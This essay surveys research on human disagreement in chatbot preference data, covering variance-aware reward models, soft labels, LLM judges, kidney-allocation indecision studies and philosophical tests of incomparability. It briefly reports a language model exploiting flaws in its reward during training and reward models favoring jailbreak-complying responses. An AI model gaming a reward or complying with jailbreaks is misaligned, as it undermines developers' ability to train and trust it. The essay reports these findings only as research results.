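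Neither method accounts for how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and each lose one point of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain ten, mentioning it adds 1.2 points on average. But 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it, so the reward model gives it a margin of −1.39.

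### A mean and a variance for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed having the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They trained such a model on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Although the training data didn't label which goal each annotator had used, the model estimated a wider range of scores where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing responses with wide ranges made the model much less likely to favor responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

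Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to disagreement between people. Their model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. The difference between the two rewards then follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B\right).$$

Fixed cutpoints turn this difference into an answer. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. Preferences for B use the same cutpoints with negative signs. The area under the curve between two cutpoints is the predicted share of annotators who give that answer. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to match the predicted shares to the real ones as closely as possible.

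This can separate the two groups of ten annotators described at the start of the section. In the table below, the means are equal and $\rho$ is zero.

| Standard deviation of each response | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 8% | 84% | 8% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 17% | 19% | 17% | 24% |

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for similarity between responses. If two pieces of blunt feedback are nearly identical, some annotators may love both and others hate both. Each response then has a large standard deviation, but annotators have little preference between the two. Zhang and colleagues therefore set $\rho$ to the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. With a higher $\rho$, the difference between the two responses' rewards varies less and the model predicts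 more ties.

A new pair has no annotators yet, so its tie rate is unknown and the detector has to leave $\rho$ out. It calculates

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(s_A + s_B),$$

where $\lambda$ is another tuned constant, and treats low values as a sign of divergence. Two nearly identical blunt responses could set it off by mistake, since both standard deviations are large.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
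|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, ignores ties and strength of preference and has no correlation. Using ties and strength of preference improved both accuracy and detection of diverging pairs. The model in the last row predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and counts a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. It detected diverging pairs best but was slightly less accurate.

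Even with an AUROC of 0.648, the detector ranks a diverging pair below a non-diverging one about 35% of the time. It may be accurate enough to pick out pairs for extra annotation, but not to determine whether people would disagree about any particular pair.

### Model judges and divided pairs

Language models used as judges have much the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the standard judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and counted how often it chose a winner.

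| Human annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge called more ties when people did, but it was as decisive about the most divided pairs as about the agreed ones.

The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of response. When annotators disagreed over a response that complied with a harmful-sounding request and one that refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it favored those that recommended professional help and marked down those that said plainly that the chatbot couldn't comply. In a separate test with ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several readings scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, against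 6.94 for those that asked the user what they meant, though a developer could reasonably choose either policy.

Zhang and colleagues then used their detector on WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' prompts. They ranked the prompts by how divisive the responses of five leading chatbots were, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six others, a chatbot asked for clarification, and that response lost five times. They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop the judge from penalizing cautious chatbots, but the benchmark would measure less of how chatbots handle contested requests.

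### Training on every label

Soft labels keep minority votes without requiring a new kind of reward model. A 6–4 split, for example, becomes a target of 0.6 in the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority voting and with mean-and-variance models on several datasets. The results below are for models based on Llama-3.2-3B, tested on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

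| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry, majority vote | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry, majority vote | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% |
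| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Soft labels beat majority voting in three of the four comparisons, mostly by a small margin, and lost the fourth by more than four points. The evidence for soft labels is stronger when the reward model is used to train a language model. Fang and colleagues did this with a small language model and reward models trained on MultiPref. With the majority-vote reward model, the language model soon began to exploit flaws in the reward, and its quality fell. They measured quality with a larger reward model rather than human ratings.

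A soft label of 0.5 still doesn't show whether ten people called a tie or split five to five. A model with variances can express the difference, but Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise choices alone can't pin the variances down. In their model,

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every mean and every standard deviation is ten times as large, all the probabilities stay the same. A 60–40 split could come from a small difference in quality and little disagreement, or from a large difference and a lot of disagreement.

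Their solution is to add anchors, labels that place a single response above or below each of two fixed levels of quality. With the levels at −1 and 1, a response that 84% of judgments place above the lower level and 16% place above the upper one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is almost 4. Like a "both bad" vote, an anchor label records a response's level of quality.

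The version with anchors did best in three of the four sets of results. But a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced the anchor labels in these experiments, so part of the gain may come from copying a capable judge. One model's label for a response also doesn't measure how much people disagree about it.

### Different weights on the same qualities

Another approach models each judge separately. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 21 language models as judges to compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. The researchers predicted each judge's overall choice from a weighted sum of its attribute judgments, so the weights describe the judge's priorities.

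The judges mostly saw the same differences but weighed them differently. Even when two judges chose opposite winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer on insight found plan A more insightful. The weights fitted to the attributes differed between judges but stayed nearly the same when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the same judge's data. Judges agreed less often on some attributes that have right answers, such as factual accuracy (64.2%), so not all of the disagreement was about priorities.

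Learning new weights from a dataset's own preference labels, without changing the attribute judgments, raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer could in principle fit separate weights to each human annotator in the same way. Separate weights would explain a five-to-five split much better than a margin of zero does. They would not help with an annotator who is torn between two responses, because a weighted sum is nearly always higher for one response.

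To fit weights to people, developers need to know who gave which label, but many datasets contain only the combined result. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for releasing individual annotations and points to HelpSteer2, which now includes them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that training can still end in one selected answer even when the developer has accounted for diversity.

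### Could it be carelessness?

Much of this work treats disagreement as a difference in values or taste, but annotators may also disagree because they misread a response, got tired or had no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators make up a preference when asked, and that the field has no good way to identify these answers. With only a few labels per pair, it is hard to rule out any of these causes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean one person misread the post.

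Asking people to judge the same pair twice gives a rough measure of the noise in their choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices of "slightly better" were less consistent than choices of "much better", and the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

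That much noise would produce a lot of apparent disagreement. Suppose everyone prefers the same response in each pair but picks it only 80% of the time. A person asked twice would then give the same answer 68% of the time, as in the study, and four such annotators would fail to be unanimous on 59% of pairs. The 39% of MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged therefore don't by themselves prove that people want different things. The study is small, though, and its pairs may have been harder than MultiPref's.

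Replacing crowdworkers with experts would not eliminate disagreement. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every MultiPref pair, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. This suggests that carelessness and ignorance are not the main causes of disagreement.

Jha also looked at the 2,885 pairs on which both experts gave the same answer and both crowdworkers gave the same answer. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. This could happen without a real difference between the groups. Under the 80% assumption, two pairs of annotators with the same underlying preference would still contradict each other about 11% of the time when each pair is unanimous.

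A small human study by Cao and colleagues gives better evidence that annotators really do differ in their preferences. Seven people judged 21 cases on which the language models had disagreed. They agreed on only 57.6% of overall choices but on 92.8% of attribute comparisons. Careless readers would have disagreed about the attributes as well. The researchers selected the cases and may have chosen attributes that were easy to compare, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.

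The detection results also suggest that the disagreement is real. Zhang and colleagues' models predicted from the text, somewhat better than chance, which pairs would divide annotators. That would be impossible if annotators disagreed only because they lost concentration at random. Error remains possible, because hard pairs can also cause predictable mistakes. It is least plausible for the pairs with significant preferences on both sides, since strong preferences seem to be more stable. Having the MultiPref annotators judge the same pairs again would give a clearer answer. If the same person dissents again, the disagreement is probably real.

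### What disagreement shows about incomparability

Suppose five annotators firmly prefer blunt feedback and five firmly prefer gentle feedback. For Wang, whether options are incomparable for an agent depends on that agent's own preferences, so the two responses are not incomparable for any of these annotators. If a group is defined as preferring one response only when all its members do, this group has no preference. But that follows from the definition, and it would hold even if the annotators disagreed because half of them had misread the prompt.

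Disagreement matters more on another account. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) define value in terms of the preferences a person may reasonably have. A is better than B if every permissible ranking places A above B, and they are equally good if every permissible ranking places them level. If the permissible rankings differ, A and B are incomparable. The clearest case is when preferring A and preferring B are both permissible.

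On this account, two options can be incomparable even if nobody is undecided between them. Someone who firmly prefers blunt feedback may accept that a preference for gentle feedback is just as reasonable. A firm ranking therefore doesn't show that the responses are comparable.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also treat incomparability as a matter of degree. They suggest that Einstein and Bach are incomparable as geniuses, that it is somewhat easier to favor Einstein over Chopin and easier still to favor him over Schumann, and that Einstein was simply a greater genius than Salieri. If almost all permissible rankings place A above B, they call A "almost better". Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider these degrees a step forward but argue that using them to solve the population ethics puzzle they were designed for has serious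 drawbacks.

Hájek and Rabinowicz mean a proportion of permissible rankings, not of people, so a 6–4 vote is not such a degree. If an annotator prefers a response because they overlooked a false claim in it, the facts don't support that preference. At least some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues traced to errors probably arose this way. A ranking can also be permissible even if none of the ten annotators holds it. For example, ten people who share a background, or who follow instructions to put truthfulness before helpfulness, may vote unanimously on a pair that other reasonable people would rank the other way.

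Many splits also arise simply because annotators assume different users or read the prompt differently. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asks what it means. A more technical explanation may be better for a physics student and a simpler one for a child. Annotators may all agree once they know who is asking. They may also agree once they know which meaning is intended in a prompt with two readings. Such prompts account for about a fifth of diverging pairs in both datasets.

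A split vote is better evidence of incomparability when these explanations don't apply. The annotators would have to know who is asking and why, agree about the facts, and give the same answer when asked again. If they still disagreed, the most likely reason would be that they weigh qualities such as honesty and encouragement differently. Hájek and Rabinowicz trace most incomparability to a range of admissible weights for such qualities, with no fixed rate for trading one against another. The human raters in Cao and colleagues' study came fairly close to this case, since they mostly agreed about the attributes but still chose different winners.

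Even then, the vote shows only that people use different weights. Counting annotators can't tell us whether both sets of weights are reasonable, because that is a question about values. A developer could ask each annotator whether the opposite choice would also be reasonable, but no preference dataset described here includes that question. The answers would be more direct evidence than the vote, although annotators can also be wrong about what is reasonable.

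## Experiments that let people decline to choose

A split between annotators doesn't show whether any one of them was undecided. To find that out, researchers can let some people decline to choose and compare their answers with those of people who must pick. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues did this in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), using a hypothetical choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Participants read that the transplant almost always works and that the patient who doesn't receive it will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. They saw each patient's age, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis.

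### The same questions with and without a coin

In the first study, two groups of online workers answered the same 15 questions. The 62 people in one group could pick either patient or "flip a coin", while the 60 in the other had to pick a patient. On every question, both groups gave more votes to the same patient, termed the majority patient in the paper. The group with the coin option cast 581 votes for majority patients, 74 for minority patients and 275 for the coin. The other group cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for minority patients.

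Someone with only the first group's answers could drop the coin votes or split each one between the two patients, as developers do with ties. The table compares both methods with the forced result and gives the reward margin a Bradley–Terry model would learn from each set of totals.

| Votes | Majority patient | Minority patient | Majority share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin votes dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% | 2.06 |
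| Coin votes split | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% | 1.22 |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83% | 1.62 |

Neither repair reproduces the result from forced choices, and McElfresh and colleagues found both differences statistically significant. Their test treats all the votes as independent, although each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The same patient leads under either repair, but the margin changes a lot.

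Each repair assumes something about how the coin-flippers would have voted if they had to choose. Dropping their votes assumes they would have divided 89 to 11, like everyone else, while splitting the votes assumes they would have divided evenly. If the groups with and without the coin option were otherwise alike, the coin-flippers would have divided about 71 to 29. The coin took 30% of the votes in the group that had it, and the majority patients' share was 21 percentage points higher in the group without it.

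That 71% is an average over questions that behaved very differently.

| Question | Majority, minority and coin votes | Majority share, coin dropped | Majority share, coin split | Majority share, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31, 5, 26 | 86% | 71% | 63% |
| 9 | 29, 8, 25 | 78% | 67% | 72% |
| 10 | 22, 5, 35 | 81% | 64% | 90% |

(The published table lists only 2 coin votes for question 1, but the size of the group and the overall total both require 26.)

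On question 10, more than half of the first group chose the coin, yet the forced group favored the majority patient 54 to 6, so almost everyone who would have flipped a coin must have leaned the same way. On question 1, most of the people who would have flipped a coin seem to have leaned towards the minority patient, whose share of all votes was 8% with the coin and 37% without it. Dropping the coin votes therefore greatly overstates the majority patient's lead on question 1, and splitting them greatly understates it on question 10. With about 60 people per group, differences of a few points could be chance, but the largest errors are over 20 points.

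McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people sometimes flip a coin even when the options are not nearly equal. The totals alone don't establish this. Rao and Kupper's threshold model, applied to the first group's totals, predicts a forced share of about 81%, close to the actual 83%. The model explains Question 10 less well, predicting 71% when the actual share in the forced group was 90%.

In one example from the paper, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose which one to save, they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most prefer to flip a coin when that is an option. They notice the difference and agree on which patient it favors, but apparently think it is too small to decide who lives.

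### Five explanations as formulas

The second study examined why individuals choose the coin. One group again had the option of a coin and the other did not, and each had 132 people after attention checks. Everyone judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients.

McElfresh and colleagues gave each person a value for each patient, $u_A$ and $u_B$, calculated as a weighted sum of the three features. Each possible answer then gets a score $S$, and the chance of choosing the coin is

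$$P(\text{coin}) = \frac{e^{S_{\text{coin}}}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B} + e^{S_{\text{coin}}}},$$

with the same form for A and B. The explanations differ in how they calculate the scores. Each has a threshold $\lambda$, fitted to the person.

| Explanation | Score for A | Score for the coin | Without noise, the person flips when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference too small | $u_A - u_B$ | $\lambda$ | the values differ by less than $\lambda$ |
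| Difference too large | $u_A - u_B$ | $2\lvert u_A - u_B\rvert - \lambda$ | the values differ by more than $\lambda$ |
| Both too poor | $u_A$ | $\lambda$ | both values are below $\lambda$ |
| Both very good | $u_A$ | $2\min(u_A, u_B) - \lambda$ | the lower value is above $\lambda$ by more than the gap between the two values |
| Conflict between features | $\min_n (u_{A,n} - u_{B,n})$ | $\lambda$ | neither patient leads by $\lambda$ on every feature |

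In the last row, $u_{A,n}$ is the value of patient A's feature $n$ alone. "Both too poor" uses the same rule as the acceptance threshold for "both are bad" votes on Arena. "Both very good" comes from research on consumers, who often avoid choosing between two attractive products because giving one up is unpleasant. McElfresh and colleagues describe this rule as flipping a coin whenever both values are above $\lambda$, but their score for the coin also requires the values to be fairly close. They included "difference too large" only for completeness, since it seems odd to flip a coin when one option is clearly better.

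They fitted each model to 20 of each person's answers and tested it on the other 20. For comparison, they added a standard choice model (logit), random answering and a small neural network. They left out 26 people who had the coin but never used it.

| Best-fitting model | People with the coin (106) | People forced to choose (132) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference too small | 29 | 26 |
| Difference too large | 11 | 31 |
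| Both too poor | 8 | 1 |
| Both very good | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict between features | 0 | 2 |
| Logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

No single explanation fits everyone. The usual assumption in preference modeling, that people decline to choose when the difference between the options is too small, was the best fit for 29 of the 106 people with the coin. The neural network was the best fit for slightly more people, but it doesn't explain why they chose as they did, and its predictions for the median person with the coin were worse than random answering.

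Many of these wins were probably narrow. For the median person offered the coin, the "both very good" model gave each new answer a probability of about 44%, against 43% for "difference too small", 41% for logit and 39% for conflict. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. With only 20 test answers per person, such small gaps can't reliably show why a particular person flipped a coin.

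The results for the forced group are even less informative about indecision. The "difference too small" and "difference too large" models rest on opposite assumptions about when a person would rather not choose, yet their median fit to the forced answers was identical. Both did better than logit, which McElfresh and colleagues take as a sign that indecision models describe even forced choices more accurately. The better fit may have a simpler cause. In both difference models, A's score minus B's is $2(u_A - u_B)$, while in the "both too poor" and "both very good" models it is $u_A - u_B$. The researchers limited all feature weights to between −1 and 1, so this doubling let the difference models represent people who choose more decisively.

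### Does the result count against conflict?

The conflict model was not the best fit for anyone in the group with the coin. This is good evidence against the model's formula, but much weaker evidence against the idea that conflict makes people decline to choose.

The score for patient A depends only on the feature where A compares worst. Suppose A is ahead by 0.9 on age, behind by 0.1 on drinking and level on children. The score is −0.1. If A's lead on age shrinks to 0.1, the score is still −0.1, so the odds of choosing the coin over A don't change. Yet someone might well feel torn in the second case, where the two patients' advantages are equal, and would hardly feel torn in the first, where A's advantage is nine times the other patient's.

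The formula is also very strict. Suppose a person prefers younger patients, lighter drinkers and parents of more children. One patient is better on all three counts in only about 13% of the second study's random pairs. A person who required this would flip a coin for nearly all the others. A negative $\lambda$ relaxes the requirement so that a patient can be chosen despite a small disadvantage, but the size of the advantages still has no effect.

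A better model of conflict would require strong reasons on both sides that nearly balance. Flanigan and Si describe their version of conflict as a hybrid of the "both very good" and "difference too small" models. One of those two models was the best fit for 51 of the 106 people with the coin, more than for any other pair of the five models. Some of those 51 people may have been in conflict, although neither model requires it.

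Conflict between features can't explain all of the coin flips, however. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) lists the patients in 14 of the first study's 15 questions, and in nine of them the two patients differ in only one feature, so no features can conflict. Even if the other six questions were the ones with the most coin votes, at least 115 of the 275 would have come from these nine. Those voters must have had some other reason, perhaps that the difference was small or that the feature shouldn't matter.

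### What people report about hard choices

Interviews give more direct evidence of why people hesitate. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 Americans explained their choices in three kidney allocation comparisons. Two were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them.

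In one of these, patient A has a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B has no dependents and would gain 20. One participant called the choice really difficult and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose patient B for the extra years of life. Another said the positives and negatives seemed to "cancel each other out" and chose patient A, who had waited longer. In a preference dataset, these would be two ordinary votes for opposite patients. A model trained on them would learn that one person cares about life expectancy and the other about waiting time, although both used those features only to settle a choice they found hard.

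Other participants hesitated for different reasons. One tried to award points for each feature, found the patients equal and struggled to choose. That participant and three others wanted more information, which they said could change their judgment. Another chose a patient but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." In all, six of the 20 expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and four changed an opinion during the interview. The sample is too small to estimate how common each reason is, but it shows that evenly matched options, missing information and distress can all make people hesitate in the same task.

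People can also report conflict while giving an answer. In *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) asked 464 people in three studies whether it is right to kill one person to save others. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "totally wrong" to "totally right", then rated how conflicted they had felt. In all three studies, people who chose one of the two middle answers reported more conflict than those who chose an extreme.

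People felt least conflicted in the scenarios with the strongest reasons to kill, such as when the victim was doomed anyway and the death would save 100,000 people. The few who still disapproved in those scenarios tended to feel more conflicted than those who approved. When the only reason to kill was to save five people, those who approved tended to feel more conflicted.

Rosas and colleagues gave participants no option to decline, so their studies can't show whether conflicted people would have taken one. They also had people judge a single action rather than compare two. But the results suggest that a moderate answer can conceal conflict. If the same holds for chatbot responses, some "slightly better" labels come from annotators who saw strong reasons on both sides, and others from annotators who saw little difference. A separate question about conflict could help distinguish these labels,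 though it would add a few seconds per pair.

### Language models rarely flip the coin

Developers who use language models as judges could also let them decline to choose. Dickerson and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku the 14 kidney questions, 60 times each, with "flip a coin" as a third answer. The models rarely chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less than people did.

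Indecision stayed rare under every wording the researchers tried in place of the coin: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference for a few models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. Making the output more random led two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to choose the coin more often. At the highest setting, they chose it almost every time, but they also frequently wrote gibberish.

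Training on human decisions led models to choose a coin flip, though often for different pairs of patients than people did. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions from McElfresh and colleagues' second study. None of the four had expressed indecision before training. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

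Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because the prompts described the patients but not the person answering, and people use the coin for different reasons. If a person and a model each flipped a coin on a random 30% of pairs, 70% of the model's flips would fall on pairs where the person had chosen a patient. The trained models may have learned roughly how often people decline to choose, but not much about when they do.

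All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. The experiment still shows that an AI judge given a "tie" or "can't decide" option won't necessarily use it as people would. To find out, a developer would have to compare the judge's answers with human answers on the same pairs.

### What a coin flip expresses

Someone may choose a coin flip because it is fair, since it gives each patient an equal chance of the kidney. They may not be undecided at all. They may slightly prefer to give the kidney to the lighter drinker but think that no one should die over one drink a week. On this reading, the coin flip is their first choice among three options, and a question that forces them to pick a patient removes it.

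Others may use the coin to avoid responsibility. McElfresh and colleagues raise both possibilities and think their model fits suggest that people sometimes flip a coin to escape a difficult decision. But none of the five formulas includes fairness or responsibility, so the fits can't distinguish these motives. One participant in Keswani and colleagues' study did express a wish to avoid responsibility, hoping a computer could make the decision so that they wouldn't feel regret or guilt.

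A better experiment would give people separate answers for "they have equal claims", "I can't decide" and "someone else should decide". The alternative wordings that Dickerson and colleagues tried on language models would be a useful starting point for human participants. The coin was also free, so the study can't measure how much people wanted to avoid choosing. Charging a small price for declining would help.

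Fairness probably matters much less when people compare chatbot responses. There is no duty to give each response an equal chance of being chosen, and an annotator who picks the worse piece of feedback on a short story doesn't endanger anyone. So the 30% of votes that went to the coin is a poor guide to how often annotators would decline. They may decline less often because little is at stake, or more often because comparing two long texts takes more work than comparing three facts about each patient.

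The kidney patients also differ only in features that the researchers chose. Two chatbot responses can differ in tone, accuracy, length and many other ways that nobody has listed, and one annotator may notice a difference that another misses. Fitting formulas like those above to chat data would require ratings of individual qualities, such as the helpfulness and truthfulness judgments in MultiPref. It would be much easier to repeat the comparison between the groups with and without a coin, which needs only one set of response pairs and two versions of the screen.

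## Tests that separate indifference from incomparability

If someone flips a coin to choose between two kidney patients, we know they didn't want to pick one, but not whether they found the patients equal or couldn't compare them. Philosophers distinguish these possibilities with the small-improvement test, in which they make one option slightly better and ask whether the person now prefers it.

### The small-improvement test

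Ronald de Sousa described such cases in the 1970s. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treated the pattern as the mark of incommensurability, and Ruth Chang later used it in her argument for parity as a fourth relation.

Wang states the test in terms of preferences, which makes it easy to apply to the short story. Suppose blunt response A mistakenly calls the narrator's aunt her mother, and response A⁺ is identical except that it gets the aunt right. The argument about the annotator who is torn between blunt and gentle feedback has four premises:

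1. He prefers neither A nor B.
2. He prefers A⁺ to A.
3. He does not prefer A⁺ to B.
4. If he found A and B equally good, he would prefer to B anything that he prefers to A.

If A and B were equal for him, he would have to prefer A⁺ to B, and he doesn't. So they are not equal, and since he prefers neither, they are incomparable.

The fourth premise follows from transitivity. If two parcels weigh the same, anything heavier than one is heavier than the other. The other three premises are reports about the annotator's preferences and can be wrong. He may not notice the correction, or may not care which relative it is. The correction also must not change the conflict. If A⁺ were kinder as well as more accurate, he might pick it for its kindness.

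Ignorance can produce the same answers as conflict. The annotator who reads little fiction can't tell whether A's criticism of the first three pages is fair, and getting the aunt right doesn't help her choose, although one response may well be better by her own standards. Wang mentions but rejects epistemicism, a minority view on which all hard choices are like hers. The test alone can't show whether Wang is right, because a tie that survives the improvement is evidence against indifference but could reflect either conflict or uncertainty.

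Ratings of separate qualities can't replace the test. Wang compares three apples and four oranges with one apple and seven oranges. Each bundle has more of one fruit, whether the shopper finds the bundles equal or can't compare them. Likewise, a MultiPref annotator who prefers A for truthfulness and B for helpfulness, then marks an overall tie, may have weighed the two qualities and judged the responses equally good.

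### When one improvement is too small

An annotator with a tie threshold can give the same answers without any conflict. Suppose she calls a tie whenever two scores are within 1 point of each other, and she scores A at 4.2, B at 5.0 and A⁺ at 5.4. She ties A with B because they are 0.8 apart, and B with A⁺ because they are 0.4 apart, but she prefers A⁺ to A because it is 1.2 points better. Economists call this pattern intransitive indifference, because her ties don't carry over from one pair to the next.

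A second improvement exposes her. Let A⁺⁺ be A⁺ with a useful remark about a slip in the story's timeline, and suppose she prefers it to A⁺. With a threshold of $\eta$ for every comparison, her answers imply

$$r_{A^{++}} - r_{A^{+}} > \eta, \qquad r_{A^{+}} - r_A > \eta, \qquad r_A - r_B \geq -\eta.$$

The last inequality holds because she tied A with B, so A can't be more than $\eta$ behind. Adding the three gives

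$$r_{A^{++}} - r_B > \eta + \eta - \eta = \eta.$$

She must therefore prefer A⁺⁺ to B. With only one improvement, the same sum gives $r_{A^{+}} - r_B > 0$, which still allows a tie. If someone prefers A⁺⁺ to A⁺ and A⁺ to A but ties B with both A and A⁺⁺, no set of scores with a common threshold fits the answers. The answers must all come from one person, because a chemist and a layperson may have different thresholds.

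Real answers are noisy, so the prediction is about how quickly ties should disappear. The table uses the Rao–Kupper model with $\theta = 2$ and assumes that A and B start with equal scores.

| How often each improved version beats the one before it | Ties, A against B | Ties, A⁺ against B | Ties, A⁺⁺ against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 26% | 13% |
| 75% | 33% | 17% | 4% |
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 0.5% |

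If annotators pick each improvement only 60% of the time, a fair number of ties should remain after both, but at 90% almost none should. Davidson's model, set to start at the same 33%, predicts 9% and then 1% in the last row. The test therefore works best with improvements that nearly everyone accepts but that don't settle the original dispute.

### A threshold for one pair

Someone who favors thresholds can reply that the threshold needn't be the same for every pair. A and A⁺ differ in one word, so a tiny difference is easy to see. A and B differ in almost every sentence, so the threshold between them could be 4 points instead of 1, and both improvements together might not reach it. With that change, the threshold explanation fits again. The reply is plausible because Ameli and colleagues found that a single threshold fits pairings of chatbots badly.

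Some economists don't try to separate indifference from incomparability. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) models people who can distinguish two options only when the options are at least a certain number of places apart in a ranking. It calls such preferences incomplete and says that people treat nearby options as "incomparable or indifferent".

Improving A further won't settle the question, because A could eventually win under both explanations. The torn annotator would presumably choose blunt feedback if it came with a magazine editor's offer to publish the story. A more useful question is why one pair has a larger threshold than another.

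Suppose A is ahead by 6 points on honesty and B by 6 on encouragement. The annotator thinks honesty deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight and hasn't settled on a figure. If $w$ is the weight on honesty, A's overall lead is

$$6w - 6(1 - w) = 12w - 6,$$

which runs from −1.2 to 1.2. Suppose he prefers one response only if it is ahead at every weight in his range. The economist Robert Aumann's 1962 theory of incomplete preferences has the same form, as Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, explain: a person prefers one gamble to another only if every one of several utility functions agrees.

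Now let each improvement add 0.5 points whatever the weight.

| Comparison | Lead at 40% weight on honesty | Lead at 60% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1.2 | 1.2 | No preference |
| A⁺ over A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Prefers A⁺ |
| A⁺⁺ over A⁺ | 0.5 | 0.5 | Prefers A⁺⁺ |
| A⁺⁺ over B | −0.2 | 2.2 | No preference |
| A with three improvements over B | 0.3 | 2.7 | Prefers A |

The annotator behaves as if he had a threshold of 1.2 for this pair and none between versions of A. This apparent threshold depends on the size of the opposing advantages. If A were ahead by only 1 point on honesty and B by only 1 on encouragement, the lead would range from −0.2 to 0.2, and the first improvement would break the tie.

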